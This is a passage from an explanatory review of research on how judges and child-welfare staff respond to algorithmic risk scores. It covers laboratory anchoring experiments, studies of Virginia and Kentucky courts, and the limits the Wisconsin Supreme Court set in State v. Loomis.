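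An index of 0.4 can also serve as an estimate of the average weight of advice. Two randomly chosen groups should form about the same first impression of a defendant, so if both give the score the same weight, their final ratings will differ by that weight times the gap between the displayed scores. A weight of 0.4 would not have been obviously too high for genuine scores, because COMPAS was right about 65% of these defendants, while participants who saw no score in Vaccaro and Waldo's other experiment, which also tested a disclaimer, were right about 54%.

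The experiment shows that people follow a wrong score, but not that they reason badly. Participants had read that COMPAS uses machine learning to predict crime, and nothing suggested that anyone had tampered with the results. COMPAS does not give scores of 0, but a layperson could hardly be expected to know that. Some participants said afterwards that they had used the score as a starting point, and others said they had used it to check their own opinion.

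This task also differs greatly from sentencing, because participants rated risk on the same scale as the scores and could simply copy the number. The scores in Vaccaro and Waldo's profiles also came with risk labels. A defendant with a real score of 5 would have appeared as a 2 labeled low or an 8 labeled high, and the labels may have influenced participants as much as the numbers did.

Vaccaro and Waldo expect judges to respond as their participants did, because professionals and laypeople have anchored to a similar degree in other research. In a 1987 study, asking prices influenced estate agents' and students' valuations of a house by similar amounts. These findings are a reason to expect judges to anchor when they estimate risk, but they don't measure how many months a higher estimate would add to a sentence.

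### How often people change a yes-or-no prediction

Risk scores seem to have much less influence in experiments where people only predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) tested 103 Americans, most of whom said they had served on a jury. Participants read descriptions of 50 defendants from Broward County and predicted whether each would commit a crime within two years. They then saw a computer program's prediction, were told that the program was correct for 68% of defendants, and could change their answer.

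Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions (7.6%). This understates the program's influence, because they had already agreed with it 71.7% of the time and so had no reason to change. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 340 times (23%). The other 50 changes were away from the program's answer.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that the program had more influence when it predicted that a defendant would not reoffend. Their counts support this only if changes are measured as a share of all cases, rather than as a share of the answers that initially contradicted the program. When the program predicted no new crime, contradicting answers fell from 1,149 to 939, or by 18%. When it predicted a new crime, they fell from 309 to 229, or by 26%. Most changes were from "yes" to "no" because participants had initially predicted reoffending much more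 often than the program did, so more answers could change in that direction.

Even 23% is compatible with the seemingly larger shift in Vaccaro and Waldo's ratings, because a yes-or-no answer changes only when the estimate behind it crosses 50%. Suppose someone puts a defendant's risk at 30% and so answers "no". The program predicts a new crime, which she takes to mean a risk of 60%. If she gives this a weight of 0.5, her estimate rises to 45%, and her answer is still "no". The 15-point move would show up in a rating but not in a yes-or-no answer. To change her answer, she would have to give the program a weight of more than two-thirds. Someone who began at 48% would switch with a weight of less than 0.2.

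The designs also differ. Vaccaro and Waldo compared people who saw scores up to 6 points apart, whereas Grgić-Hlača and colleagues compared each person's answers before and after seeing a single prediction. People may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given.

A risk score could add months to many sentences yet leave most choices between prison and probation unchanged, because judges can adjust the length of a term by small amounts, while choosing between prison and probation is roughly a yes-or-no decision. An experiment that records only the type of sentence would miss this effect.

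Participants in the yes-or-no experiment probably relied on the program too little. Changing their predictions raised their accuracy only from 60.2% to 61.6%, but adopting all of the program's predictions would have raised it to about 68%. Further versions of the experiment, with only 20 people each, tested ways to increase the program's influence. Neither telling people whether each defendant had reoffended nor paying them for correct answers made a detectable difference. Paying them to agree with the program roughly doubled the share of predictions they changed, to between 14% and 16%.

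Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, also found that people made too little use of a tool. Their participants assessed defendants for release before trial and had a financial incentive to report their true beliefs. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants who saw a risk tool's predictions were more accurate than those who did not, but still significantly less accurate than the tool.

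Average accuracy can hide differences between groups. The tool's predictions made participants less likely to wrongly expect a crime, for both black and white defendants, but among high-risk defendants the effect differed by race. People can give a tool too little weight overall and still apply it unevenly by race.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that research so far has found no sign of over-reliance on risk tools. That is a fair conclusion from experiments that used unaltered predictions, but those experiments can't show how well people notice a wrong one. A weight of 0.4 may be too low for an accurate score and much too high for one altered by 3 points, and Vaccaro and Waldo's participants had little chance of telling which kind they were seeing.

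### Police officers, lawyers and a few judges

People who work in criminal justice might treat scores differently from the public. For *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (2025), Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues surveyed 1,019 people with experience in the field. About 42% were lawyers or law students, 31% had worked as paralegals and 29% had worked in law enforcement. About 29 people (2.8%) were judges, too few to analyze separately.

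Kennedy and colleagues had respondents read eight defendant profiles from Broward County and estimate the chance that each defendant would commit another felony within two years. Respondents then received advice as a percentage and could revise their estimate. The study attributed the same advice to a survey of 286 people like the respondent, a judge with more than ten years' experience, or an algorithm based on thousands of past cases.

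Most respondents trusted themselves more than any of these sources, and 79% gave the advice a weight below 0.5. In an earlier experiment with a national sample, 72% did. The method may overstate the weights, because it ignores whether people moved toward the advice or away from it. Someone who moves from 30% to 20% after advice of 50% is counted as giving it a weight of 0.5, but the true weight is −0.5.

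Respondents gave the algorithm's advice about 6% more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12% more than the survey's. This suggests that they treated the advice at least partly as information, because the source would make no difference if a number influenced people only by coming to mind easily. They may not have weighed the advice correctly, since they had no figures on the accuracy of any source, and the average estimate of 286 people may be better than one judge's.

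Respondents' comments about the algorithm were a poor guide to how they used it. One wrote that "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but had changed every forecast to match the algorithm's. Others said they trusted it but gave it less weight than the average respondent did.

Kennedy and colleagues also asked the same people to choose a sentence for a first offender who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to transport cocaine. The guidelines suggested five to fifteen years. Respondents read that a prosecutor, a probation officer, an experienced judge or an algorithm had rated the defendant low risk and recommended two years. They chose sentences closer to two years when the recommendation came from the prosecutor or the probation officer than when it came from the judge or the algorithm.

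One explanation is that leniency is more persuasive from a prosecutor, who normally asks for a longer sentence. But everyone in this experiment saw the same two-year figure, so the results can't show how much the figure itself changed the sentences. The figure was also a recommended sentence, not a risk score. The experiment is more useful as evidence about how a score could influence sentences indirectly, through a probation officer's recommendation. The results suggest that a recommendation would carry more weight from a probation officer than from an algorithm.

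### An experiment with 340 judges

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) ran the best experiment on how a risk assessment affects judges' sentences, reported in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*. They gave 340 judges with sentencing experience a written case about a man convicted of a drug offence and asked them to choose probation, jail or prison. A judge could reasonably choose either probation or incarceration in this case.

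Each judge read one of four versions. In two of them the defendant was relatively poor, a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and in the other two he was a computer technician with a degree. One version of each pair included risk assessment information, which placed him at moderate to high risk. The information was the same for both men. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a digest of the article, quotes the resulting probabilities of incarceration:

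| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% | +15.4 points |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% | −15.1 points |

The two changes almost exactly cancelled out, so the average probability of prison or jail across both defendants was about 53% with or without the risk information. Researchers who recorded only the overall incarceration rate would have concluded that the information had no effect, although it made incarceration considerably more likely for one man and less likely for the other.

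Anchoring does not explain this pattern well. If judges had moved their impressions of both men towards the same score, the difference between the defendants should have shrunk. Instead it reversed, from 14 points in the poor man's favour to 17 points against him.

Skeem and colleagues suggest that the risk assessment changed how judges interpreted the defendant's poverty. Judges may see hardship as a partial excuse when they are thinking about blame, but as a sign that the defendant will reoffend when they are thinking about risk. On this account, the assessment influenced judges mainly by shifting their attention from blame to risk, and the particular score may have mattered less.

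The explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known. Skeem and colleagues had tentatively expected the information to affect both defendants alike. The estimates are also imprecise. If about 85 judges read each version, each of the two 15-point changes has a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The evidence for the reversal is stronger, because the two changes differ by 30 points, with a margin of about 21.

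The experiment did not measure sentence length, because the judges chose only a type of sentence. It also tested the effect of adding an assessment, not of changing a score, so it doesn't show what the same judges would have done with a 3 instead of an 8. Skeem and colleagues add that the effect may be weaker in court, where judges meet the defendant and read a fuller file, and that it may not extend to other offences, lower-risk defendants or cases that leave the judge less choice.

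### When software displays the wrong score

Giving officials false scores in real cases as an experiment would be unethical, but faulty software can do it by accident. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied such a fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that rates each case from 1 to 20, using official records on the people involved. It labels the riskiest cases mandatory, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

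After the tool was in use, the county discovered a fault that had made the tool calculate some scores from incorrect data. For example, some database searches had wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga and her colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

Staff did pay attention to the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases it would have rated as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The overall rate of investigation stayed at about 45%, so the tool changed which cases they investigated but not how many.

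But they followed the software less when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of the cases it displayed as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those in which the score was too low, and about 30% of the rest. These extra investigations seem to have been well chosen. More than half of the investigations into cases scored too low led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of the other investigations.

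De-Arteaga and colleagues also separately analyzed the cases that should have been mandatory. Staff investigated about the same share of them whatever score the software displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score influenced every decision equally, this share should have fallen with the score, so the result is good evidence against uniform anchoring. Staff were less successful with scores that were too high, and investigated overrated cases less often only in the top group of scores.

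However, the fault affected families with particular kinds of records rather than a random set, and an alarming call may have led staff to investigate some cases whose scores were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues can't tell whether a worker noticed a wrong score or would have investigated anyway, but in both cases the worker did not simply follow the displayed score.

The hotline staff also had advantages over Vaccaro and Waldo's participants, who had only a few lines about each defendant. The staff had heard the call, could look up the correct records themselves, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people who had always worked with a score would do as well. Like the hotline staff, sentencing judges have a detailed file, but some have never sentenced without risk scores.

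The type of task may also matter. Much of the research on automation bias concerns cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control systems, where a person could check whether the machine is right. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts, such as a judge's estimate of reoffending, which nobody can check at the time. Judges also often work under time pressure and have to answer to others for their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite findings that time pressure increases reliance on a machine, while having to answer to others reduces it.

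The hotline study found no clear sign that staff followed the tool differently for black and white children, or in poor and rich neighbourhoods. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which child-protection staff saw scores for one group of children and not for another. It reports smaller racial disparities among children with low scores when staff saw the scores. Adding a score widened disparities in the experiment by Skeem and colleagues, but it does not always do so.

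Bushway and colleagues (2012) also examined real criminal cases, in Maryland, where human error had produced the wrong sentencing recommendation. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi count the study as evidence of anchoring. If so, the anchoring was stronger in one direction than in the other. Judges were again given a recommended sentence, not a risk score.

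## How judges' decisions changed when courts introduced scores

Most evidence from working courts comes from places that introduced a tool and recorded judges' decisions before and after, because researchers rarely find a court that displayed wrong scores by accident. These records are easy to misread, since people with high scores usually have long criminal records and charging policies may change in the same year a tool is introduced. Researchers therefore look for defendants who are alike in almost everything except what the judge saw.

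### Virginia's box for low-risk offenders

The most detailed evidence on sentencing comes from Virginia. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) concludes that judges there responded to a risk tool but often departed from its recommendations. An earlier version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes the tool and most of the estimates.

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. The state aimed to free prison beds for them by keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and its sentencing commission built a tool to choose which ones. Courts across the state began using the tool in July 2002. It covers people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who have no violent convictions and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up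 points for age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. Being under 30 adds 13 points, which is more than the nine points for five or more earlier adult incarcerations.

The judge first sees a cover sheet with the guidelines' sentence range and, right beneath it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The official ticks the box if the total falls below a cutoff. The total itself is in the worksheets behind the cover sheet. The alternative is probation or something similar, or a short jail term for someone who would otherwise go to prison. Judges don't have to follow the guidelines, but they must justify in writing any sentence outside them. A tick brings the alternative within the guidelines, so a judge who chooses it doesn't have to write a justification.

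Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who scored just below the cutoff with defendants who scored just above it. These defendants differ very little in risk, but only those on one side of the cutoff have the box ticked, so if sentences jump at the cutoff, the tick is probably the reason. This method, called regression discontinuity, would fail if officials lowered the scores of defendants they wanted to help. Stevenson and Doleac checked for this and found no sign of it. Defendants' age, sex, race, recent convictions and guideline-recommended sentences did not change abruptly at the cutoff.

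Defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) also reports a difference of 1.75 months, or 16% of the average sentence of 10.7 months, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 3.3 months. The 23% figure is higher partly because it comes from a transformed scale that gives a lot of weight to the step from no jail to a short jail term.

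This is good evidence that the tick changed sentences, but not evidence of numerical anchoring, because defendants on either side of the cutoff had almost the same score.

### Longer sentences for some and shorter for others

A cutoff can't be used to measure the score's effect on defendants far from it. To study those defendants, Stevenson and Doleac compared them with similar people sentenced before 2002, when nobody had a score. They used age, sex, offence and criminal record to predict the score each earlier defendant would have received. Then they checked whether the gap between sentences for people with high and low predicted scores widened after courts adopted the tool. They used defendants the tool did not cover to account for other changes over time.

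| Defendants in Virginia | Chance of jail or prison | Sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| Just above the cutoff, compared with just below | +6 points | About 23% longer |
| Highest fifth of predicted scores, after adoption | Not estimated | About 10% longer |
| Lowest fifth of predicted scores, after adoption | Not estimated | About 7% shorter |
| Under 23, relative to older defendants, after adoption | +4 points | About 12% longer |
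| All eligible defendants, after adoption | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The tool in the last row failed to do what it was meant to do, which was to reduce the number of nonviolent offenders behind bars. Across all eligible defendants, the estimated chance of incarceration rose by 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from about −0.7 to 2.7, and the estimated average sentence rose by 0.2 months. Reoffending did not fall either.

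Stevenson and Doleac think judges responded as much to an empty box as to a ticked one. Legislators had intended a tick as a recommendation for leniency and an empty box as no recommendation. But if judges treated an empty box as a reason for jail, people without a tick would lose about as much as people with one gained.

In 2001, Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders that more closely resembles the experiments on sentencing demands, because its score changes a figure in months or years. A high score raises the top of the guidelines' range by 50%, 100% or 300%, depending on how high it is. Defendants just above the first cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were about 34% longer. Anchoring on the higher maximum may explain some of this difference, but the higher maximum also lets judges impose longer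 sentences without a written explanation, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

The sex-offender tool could only raise the guidelines' range, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after courts adopted it. A later paper, Stevenson and Doleac's *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, reports both the fall for rape and a sharp rise for sexual assault. The tool ranks defendants without giving a probability of reoffending, so judges could not easily have learned from it that rapists were less dangerous than they had thought. Several judges offered Stevenson and Doleac another explanation, that a low score gives judges a second opinion to point to if someone they release commits another crime and the public is angry.

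### Where judges departed from the tool

Judges gave an alternative punishment to 44% of the nonviolent offenders whose box was ticked and 16% of those whose box was not. Youth was one of the clearest reasons for departing from the tool. Among people with the same score and the same recommended sentence, defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive an alternative. The online appendix also compares people sentenced by the same judge, and in that comparison defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter.

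The judges probably knew that young people reoffend more. They were also less likely to incarcerate women and unemployed people than others with the same score, and Stevenson and Doleac interpret the pattern as mercy rather than poor forecasting. The tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 points relative to older defendants, as the table shows, but the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed the tool completely.

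Judges' departures could also disadvantage black defendants, who received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across the state after courts began using the tool, though they could not rule out a moderate one. Among the half of judges whose sentences jumped most at the cutoff, sentences for black defendants grew by about 17% relative to those for white defendants.

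The tool's influence faded quickly. The jump at the cutoff was largest in the first two years. It was smaller when Stevenson and Doleac moved their two-year window forward by a year, and in most later periods they could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk offenders who received an alternative also gradually fell, from 45–50% around the time of the pilot in the late 1990s to 35–40% by 2017. Training may have drawn judges' attention to the tool at first, or judges may have tried it and found it unhelpful.

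Either explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that anchoring is involuntary. In the German experiments, an irrelevant number swayed experienced judges as much as junior lawyers, so practice should not have made Virginia's judges immune. They seem to have treated the tick as advice they could stop following.

Judges differed widely in their opinions of the tool. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of the judges said that they always or almost always considered the results, and one judge told researchers "I also don't go to psychics". *Judging Risk*, a study of how Virginia's judges used the tool, reports very wide variation between judges and between court districts. It also reports that 42% of low-risk offenders received an alternative in 2016. Strong majorities of the judges it surveyed said that sentencing should take account of the risk of reoffending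 and that they lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. Some departures may therefore have occurred because judges who accepted the recommendation had no treatment programme in their county to send the offender to.

In a clearer case, Pruss interviewed judges and officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges often ignored the state's sentencing risk assessment. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute emphasises her explanation that organisations, and not only individual distrust, produce such resistance. The tool's form probably contributes too, because judges see only a few words of text and no number to anchor on.

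### Another study of Virginia, with a different conclusion

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a study, led by Yi-Jen Ho, of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. Virginia's tool was a points checklist, although Tulane calls it artificial intelligence. The tool's recommendations for alternative punishment made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration (by 16% for drug offences, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny) and shortened jail terms by almost a month on average.

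This agrees with the jump at the cutoff, but the findings on the total effect conflict. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces both incarceration and reoffending, whereas Stevenson and Doleac found no reduction in either after courts adopted the tool. The results differ partly because they cover different people. Tulane's figures describe people who received a recommendation for leniency, while Stevenson and Doleac also included those who did not, whose sentences apparently became longer.

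About 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge accepted a recommendation for an alternative to incarceration, compared with 25.7% when the judge chose incarceration instead. Ho takes this as evidence that the tool identifies people who can safely stay out of jail. But the judges decided who went into each group, so the gap may reflect their judgment rather than the tool's accuracy. If they jailed the low-scoring defendants who worried them most, and were often right to worry, the same gap would appear even if jail had no effect on reoffending.

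Stevenson and Doleac's cutoff avoids much of this problem, because a point or two on the worksheet largely determined who belonged to which group. Defendants just above the cutoff, who were incarcerated more, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years, partly because some of them spent part of that time locked up. The result for new convictions was not statistically significant. Still, these results don't support the idea that jailing low-risk offenders caused the higher reoffending in Tulane's figures.

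The two studies' findings on race are closer than they first appear. Ho found that black offenders' jail terms averaged a month longer than those of similar white offenders. Stevenson and Doleac found a 12% gap, which is a little over a month at Virginia's average sentence.

### Bail: a randomised trial

The remaining court studies concern bail. In a randomised trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, chance determined whether the judge received a risk assessment. The assessments did not significantly change how often judges made errors.

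A judge errs by demanding money from someone who would have behaved well without that condition, or by releasing without it someone who then misses court or commits an offence. The first kind of error can't be identified in any single case, because nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. But random assignment makes it possible to compare how many such errors judges make with and without the assessment. Suppose each group contains 100 defendants, including the same unknown number who would misbehave if released without having to pay. The judge demands money from 35 defendants without the assessment and from 30 with it, and in each group 10 of those released without the condition misbehave. The judge must then have demanded money from the same number of people who would have misbehaved in each group, so the five fewer demands are five fewer errors.

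The null result could mean that the judge ignored the assessments, or followed them and made different mistakes just as often. The trial could also have missed a small effect. If the two groups were equal in size and the judge made errors in about 30% of cases, the estimated difference in their error rates would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

### Bail: adding a recommendation to the same prediction

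Virginia's judges received a score and a recommendation together, so a study of Virginia can't easily separate their effects. Kentucky introduced them at different times. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) examined about 131,000 bail decisions made there between March 2011 and June 2013. Throughout this period, a court officer calculated each defendant's risk with the same checklist, worth up to 24 points, and telephoned a judge, who decided on bail within a few minutes. The officer told the judge whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but not the number of points.

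In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the scores were calculated. The recommendation was based more on policy than on forecasting. About 90% of defendants qualified for it, although judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. To match that existing rate, the threshold would have had to be 4 points instead of 14.

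Albright compares two theories of why such a recommendation might matter. If judges learn only about risk from it, nothing should change, because they already knew the risk level. If it also protects them from blame, they should become more lenient towards the people it covers. In her model, a judge cares about reputation and demands money when

chance of misconduct × cost of being blamed for it > chance that bail keeps the defendant in jail × cost of jailing him

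Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, and blame for it would carry a penalty of 10 for the judge on an arbitrary scale. Money bail would keep the defendant in jail half the time, which would carry a penalty of 3. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for release and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for bail, so the judge demands money. If a recommendation lets the judge share the blame with the legislature and lowers its penalty to 6, the expected penalty for release falls to 1.2 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the forecast is still 20%.

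After the law took effect, releases without money bail rose by about 50% among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the trend among high-risk defendants. Albright then compared cases near the boundary between 13 and 14 points. Before June 2011, only the label differed, with defendants at 13 points getting the milder one. From then on, their cases also carried a recommendation. Subtracting the earlier gap in releases without money bail from the later one isolates the effect of the recommendation, an increase of around 40%.

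The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some of the change may have come from judges hearing it for the first time. To separate the two effects, Albright used the boundary between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. From the size of the gap there before and after the law, Albright infers that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80% of cases. Accounting for the other cases lowers the effect of the recommendation to between 30% and 40%. Another version of Albright's paper gives 50% for cases near the boundary, so the exact size depends on the analysis. Albright also looked at people facing misdemeanour charges who had no risk factors, whom any judge would have recognised as low risk. Releases without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points even for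 them.

The study shows convincingly that a recommendation can change decisions when the prediction stays the same. Neither numerical anchoring on the score nor better information about risk can explain that. The study's evidence for the theory of blame is less conclusive, because a recommendation could affect decisions in other ways. Judges can also learn from a recommendation in a statute what legislators want, and a Kentucky judge who rejected it had to give a reason, though a phrase such as "flight risk" was enough. The recommendation could also be an anchor itself, since "release without money" is one of the judge's options, just as a prosecutor's nine months is a possible sentence. Albright describes her results as consistent with the theory of blame, and the support for it comes partly from remarks by officials, such as New York judges who said that the law had forced them to release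 people. The fall in Virginia's rape sentences also fits the theory. A sharper test would be whether recommendations have more influence on judges who are about to face an election.

More lenient bail decisions did not necessarily reduce the number of people in jail. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that risk tools had little effect on incarceration rates in Kentucky or Virginia. Some defendants whom judges released without money bail would have paid bail and gone home anyway.

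### Other ways to isolate a bail score

Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied Travis County, Texas, which introduced its risk assessment tool abruptly. They compared defendants booked into jail just before the change with those booked just after it. The police are unlikely to have arrested very different people from one week to the next, so the two groups should be similar, like defendants just above and below the worksheet cutoff in Virginia. The comparison measures the effect of the whole policy, including any training or new procedure that began on the same day, so it can't show that the score alone changed bail decisions.

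The economist Bo Cowgill applied the cutoff method to COMPAS, comparing defendants just above and just below a boundary between risk categories. This is closer to a test of anchoring than the Virginia cutoff, because moving from 4 to 5 changes the label from low to medium without adding a recommendation. But the score also rises by a point. Comparing the change in outcomes from 4 to 5 with the change from 5 to 6, where the label stays the same, would help show how much the label matters.

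*Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice* (2022) found little evidence that detention became shorter or that more people were released without money bail after a large county in the southeastern United States adopted a risk assessment tool. It attributed this largely to judges' use of their discretion. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large courts, describes them citing scores selectively to justify decisions about release. A judge who cites a high score when ordering detention may have wanted to detain the defendant anyway.

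### Reconciling the courts with the laboratory

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that research has found no sign of over-reliance, and much of this evidence fits that conclusion. Virginia's judges rejected most recommendations for leniency, and Pennsylvania's judges often ignored their tool. In the laboratory, by contrast, people moved their ratings by roughly 40% of the difference between two versions of a score.

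Much of the contrast may come from the scores themselves. A score that experimenters have altered disagrees sharply with the rest of the file, while a genuine score usually agrees with it because both draw on the same facts. Suppose a judge gives every score a weight of 0.4. An altered score 5 points from the judge's own rating moves that rating by 2 points. A genuine score only 1 point away moves it by 0.4 points, and upward moves in some cases offset downward moves in others. Average decisions would barely change when the court introduced the tool, even though the judge was relying on it as much as people do in the laboratory.

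Judges may also give scores less weight than laboratory participants do, because they have a longer file and often meet the defendant. They can also reject a recommendation for reasons unrelated to risk, whereas participants who only estimate risk have nothing else to consider. In Virginia, giving the scores little weight would have been sensible because the nonviolent tool's AUC was only 0.58, close to the bottom of the usual range for sentencing tools. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning alternative with more data and reached only 0.59, probably because the defendants had all been convicted of minor nonviolent offences and were too similar to tell apart easily.

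Averages also hide part of the influence. Virginia's overall incarceration rate stayed level while sentences rose for high scorers and fell for low scorers, and opposite changes cancelled out in the experiment with 340 judges. An unchanged average is therefore weak evidence that judges ignored a score, and even weaker evidence about any particular defendant.

The score was also presented differently in the laboratory and in court. Laboratory participants usually saw a number or a percentage. Virginia's judges saw a ticked box, Kentucky's heard a word over the telephone, and Pennsylvania's saw a line of text. None of the studies of sentencing courts varied the score on a bar chart like the one Loomis's judge saw, so they can't show whether such a chart has more or less influence.

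One finding counts against Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion. By the tool's measure, a sex offender just above Virginia's first cutoff was barely more dangerous than one just below it, but received a sentence about a third longer. As a response to information about risk alone, that gives far too much weight to a difference of about a point. The best defence of the judges is that they were following the guidelines, not making a forecast. In that case, the excess came from a rule that turned a small difference in score into a large difference in the recommended range. Judges could have passed the longer sentences even if they understood how little the score meant.

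## The warnings required by State v. Loomis

Virginia and Kentucky attached recommendations to their risk scores, but Wisconsin gave its judges the COMPAS bar chart without a recommendation, so they had to work out what a high score should change. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using the scores but restricted what they could use them for and required a written advisement in every presentence report that contains them.

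### Loomis's objections

Prosecutors charged Loomis with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety and possessing a firearm as a felon. He admitted two of the five under a plea agreement, and prosecutors had the other three "read in". A judge may count read-in charges against a defendant, but the sentence can't exceed the maximum for the offences he admits. Loomis's judge did not believe his account of the shooting and treated the related charges as a serious aggravating factor. His sentence therefore had a plausible explanation besides his high COMPAS scores.

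Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the judge's use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedures. He complained in part that he could not check the scores' accuracy because Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the US Supreme Court ruled for a man whom a judge had sentenced to death based partly on information his lawyers never saw.

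The Wisconsin court answered that Loomis and his judge had seen the same COMPAS report, and that he could have challenged any mistakes in it. The report listed 21 questions with his answers, such as 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Reviewing those answers lets a defendant catch errors in the data but not in the formula. Loomis could confirm that he had 12 arrests, but not whether 12 arrests deserved a score of 6 or 10.

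Loomis also argued that COMPAS compares a defendant with a group, whereas a sentence should depend on the defendant's own conduct and character. The court agreed that this could be a problem if the score determined the sentence, but thought the score could help a judge who weighed it with other information.

Loomis's last objection was that COMPAS took his sex into account, though neither side knew exactly how. Loomis believed that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared men with other men. If the state was right, the practice probably helped him, because men reoffend more on average, so a man will usually rank lower in risk among men than among everyone. The court held that using sex made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on his sex in sentencing him.

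The court upheld the sentence in July 2016, partly because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without the scores. It said it was "not in a position to evaluate or opine on the scientific reliability" of research on COMPAS, the tool that produced them. A 2007 report for California's prison department had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, but a 2010 study for the same department called it reliable. In that study, the general score reached the conventional standard of 0.70 and the violence score fell short.

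### Restrictions on using a score

Under the court's limitations, a judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision.

But the court approved several uses that come close to these. A judge may consider the score when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, when assessing whether supervision would be safe, and when setting its conditions. It may also help a judge decide whether to suspend all or part of a sentence.

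These permissions are hard to reconcile with the ban. If a judge decides that supervision in the community would be unsafe, the usual alternative is prison, so a score that informs the decision about supervision also informs the decision to imprison. Suspending part of a sentence also changes how long the offender is locked up. In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), the law professor Christopher Slobogin praised the opinion as unusually sophisticated, but pointed out that, other things being equal, a high score will make a defendant much less likely to get the minimum sentence or avoid incarceration.

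The rule about the determinative factor still allows a score to change the sentence. Suppose a judge grants probation only to defendants whose risk of reoffending she puts below 50%. From the file, she estimates a defendant's risk at 45%, but a high score raises her estimate to 55%, so she chooses prison. The score changed her decision, yet she can truthfully say that the defendant's record and the seriousness of the offence also supported prison. In *Loomis*, the court concluded that the score was not determinative because other, independent factors supported the judge's decision. By that test, the score in this example was not determinative either.

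Separately, the court requires a judge who considers a COMPAS score to explain what other factors independently support the sentence. This stops a judge from openly sentencing on the score alone, but she can easily satisfy it when the defendant has a high score, because the tool draws heavily on his criminal record and she can cite the same record. The requirement may also do little to reduce anchoring. If anchors work by selective recall, a judge needs to look for evidence that the score is misleading, but the rule requires evidence that supports the sentence she has chosen.

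Loomis's presentence report already contained a warning against using a score to choose prison or to set the severity of a sentence, both of which the court later banned. His lawyers argued in their *Reply Brief* (2015) that the COMPAS report also warned against using it for sentencing decisions. The trial judge still cited the scores when he ruled out probation.

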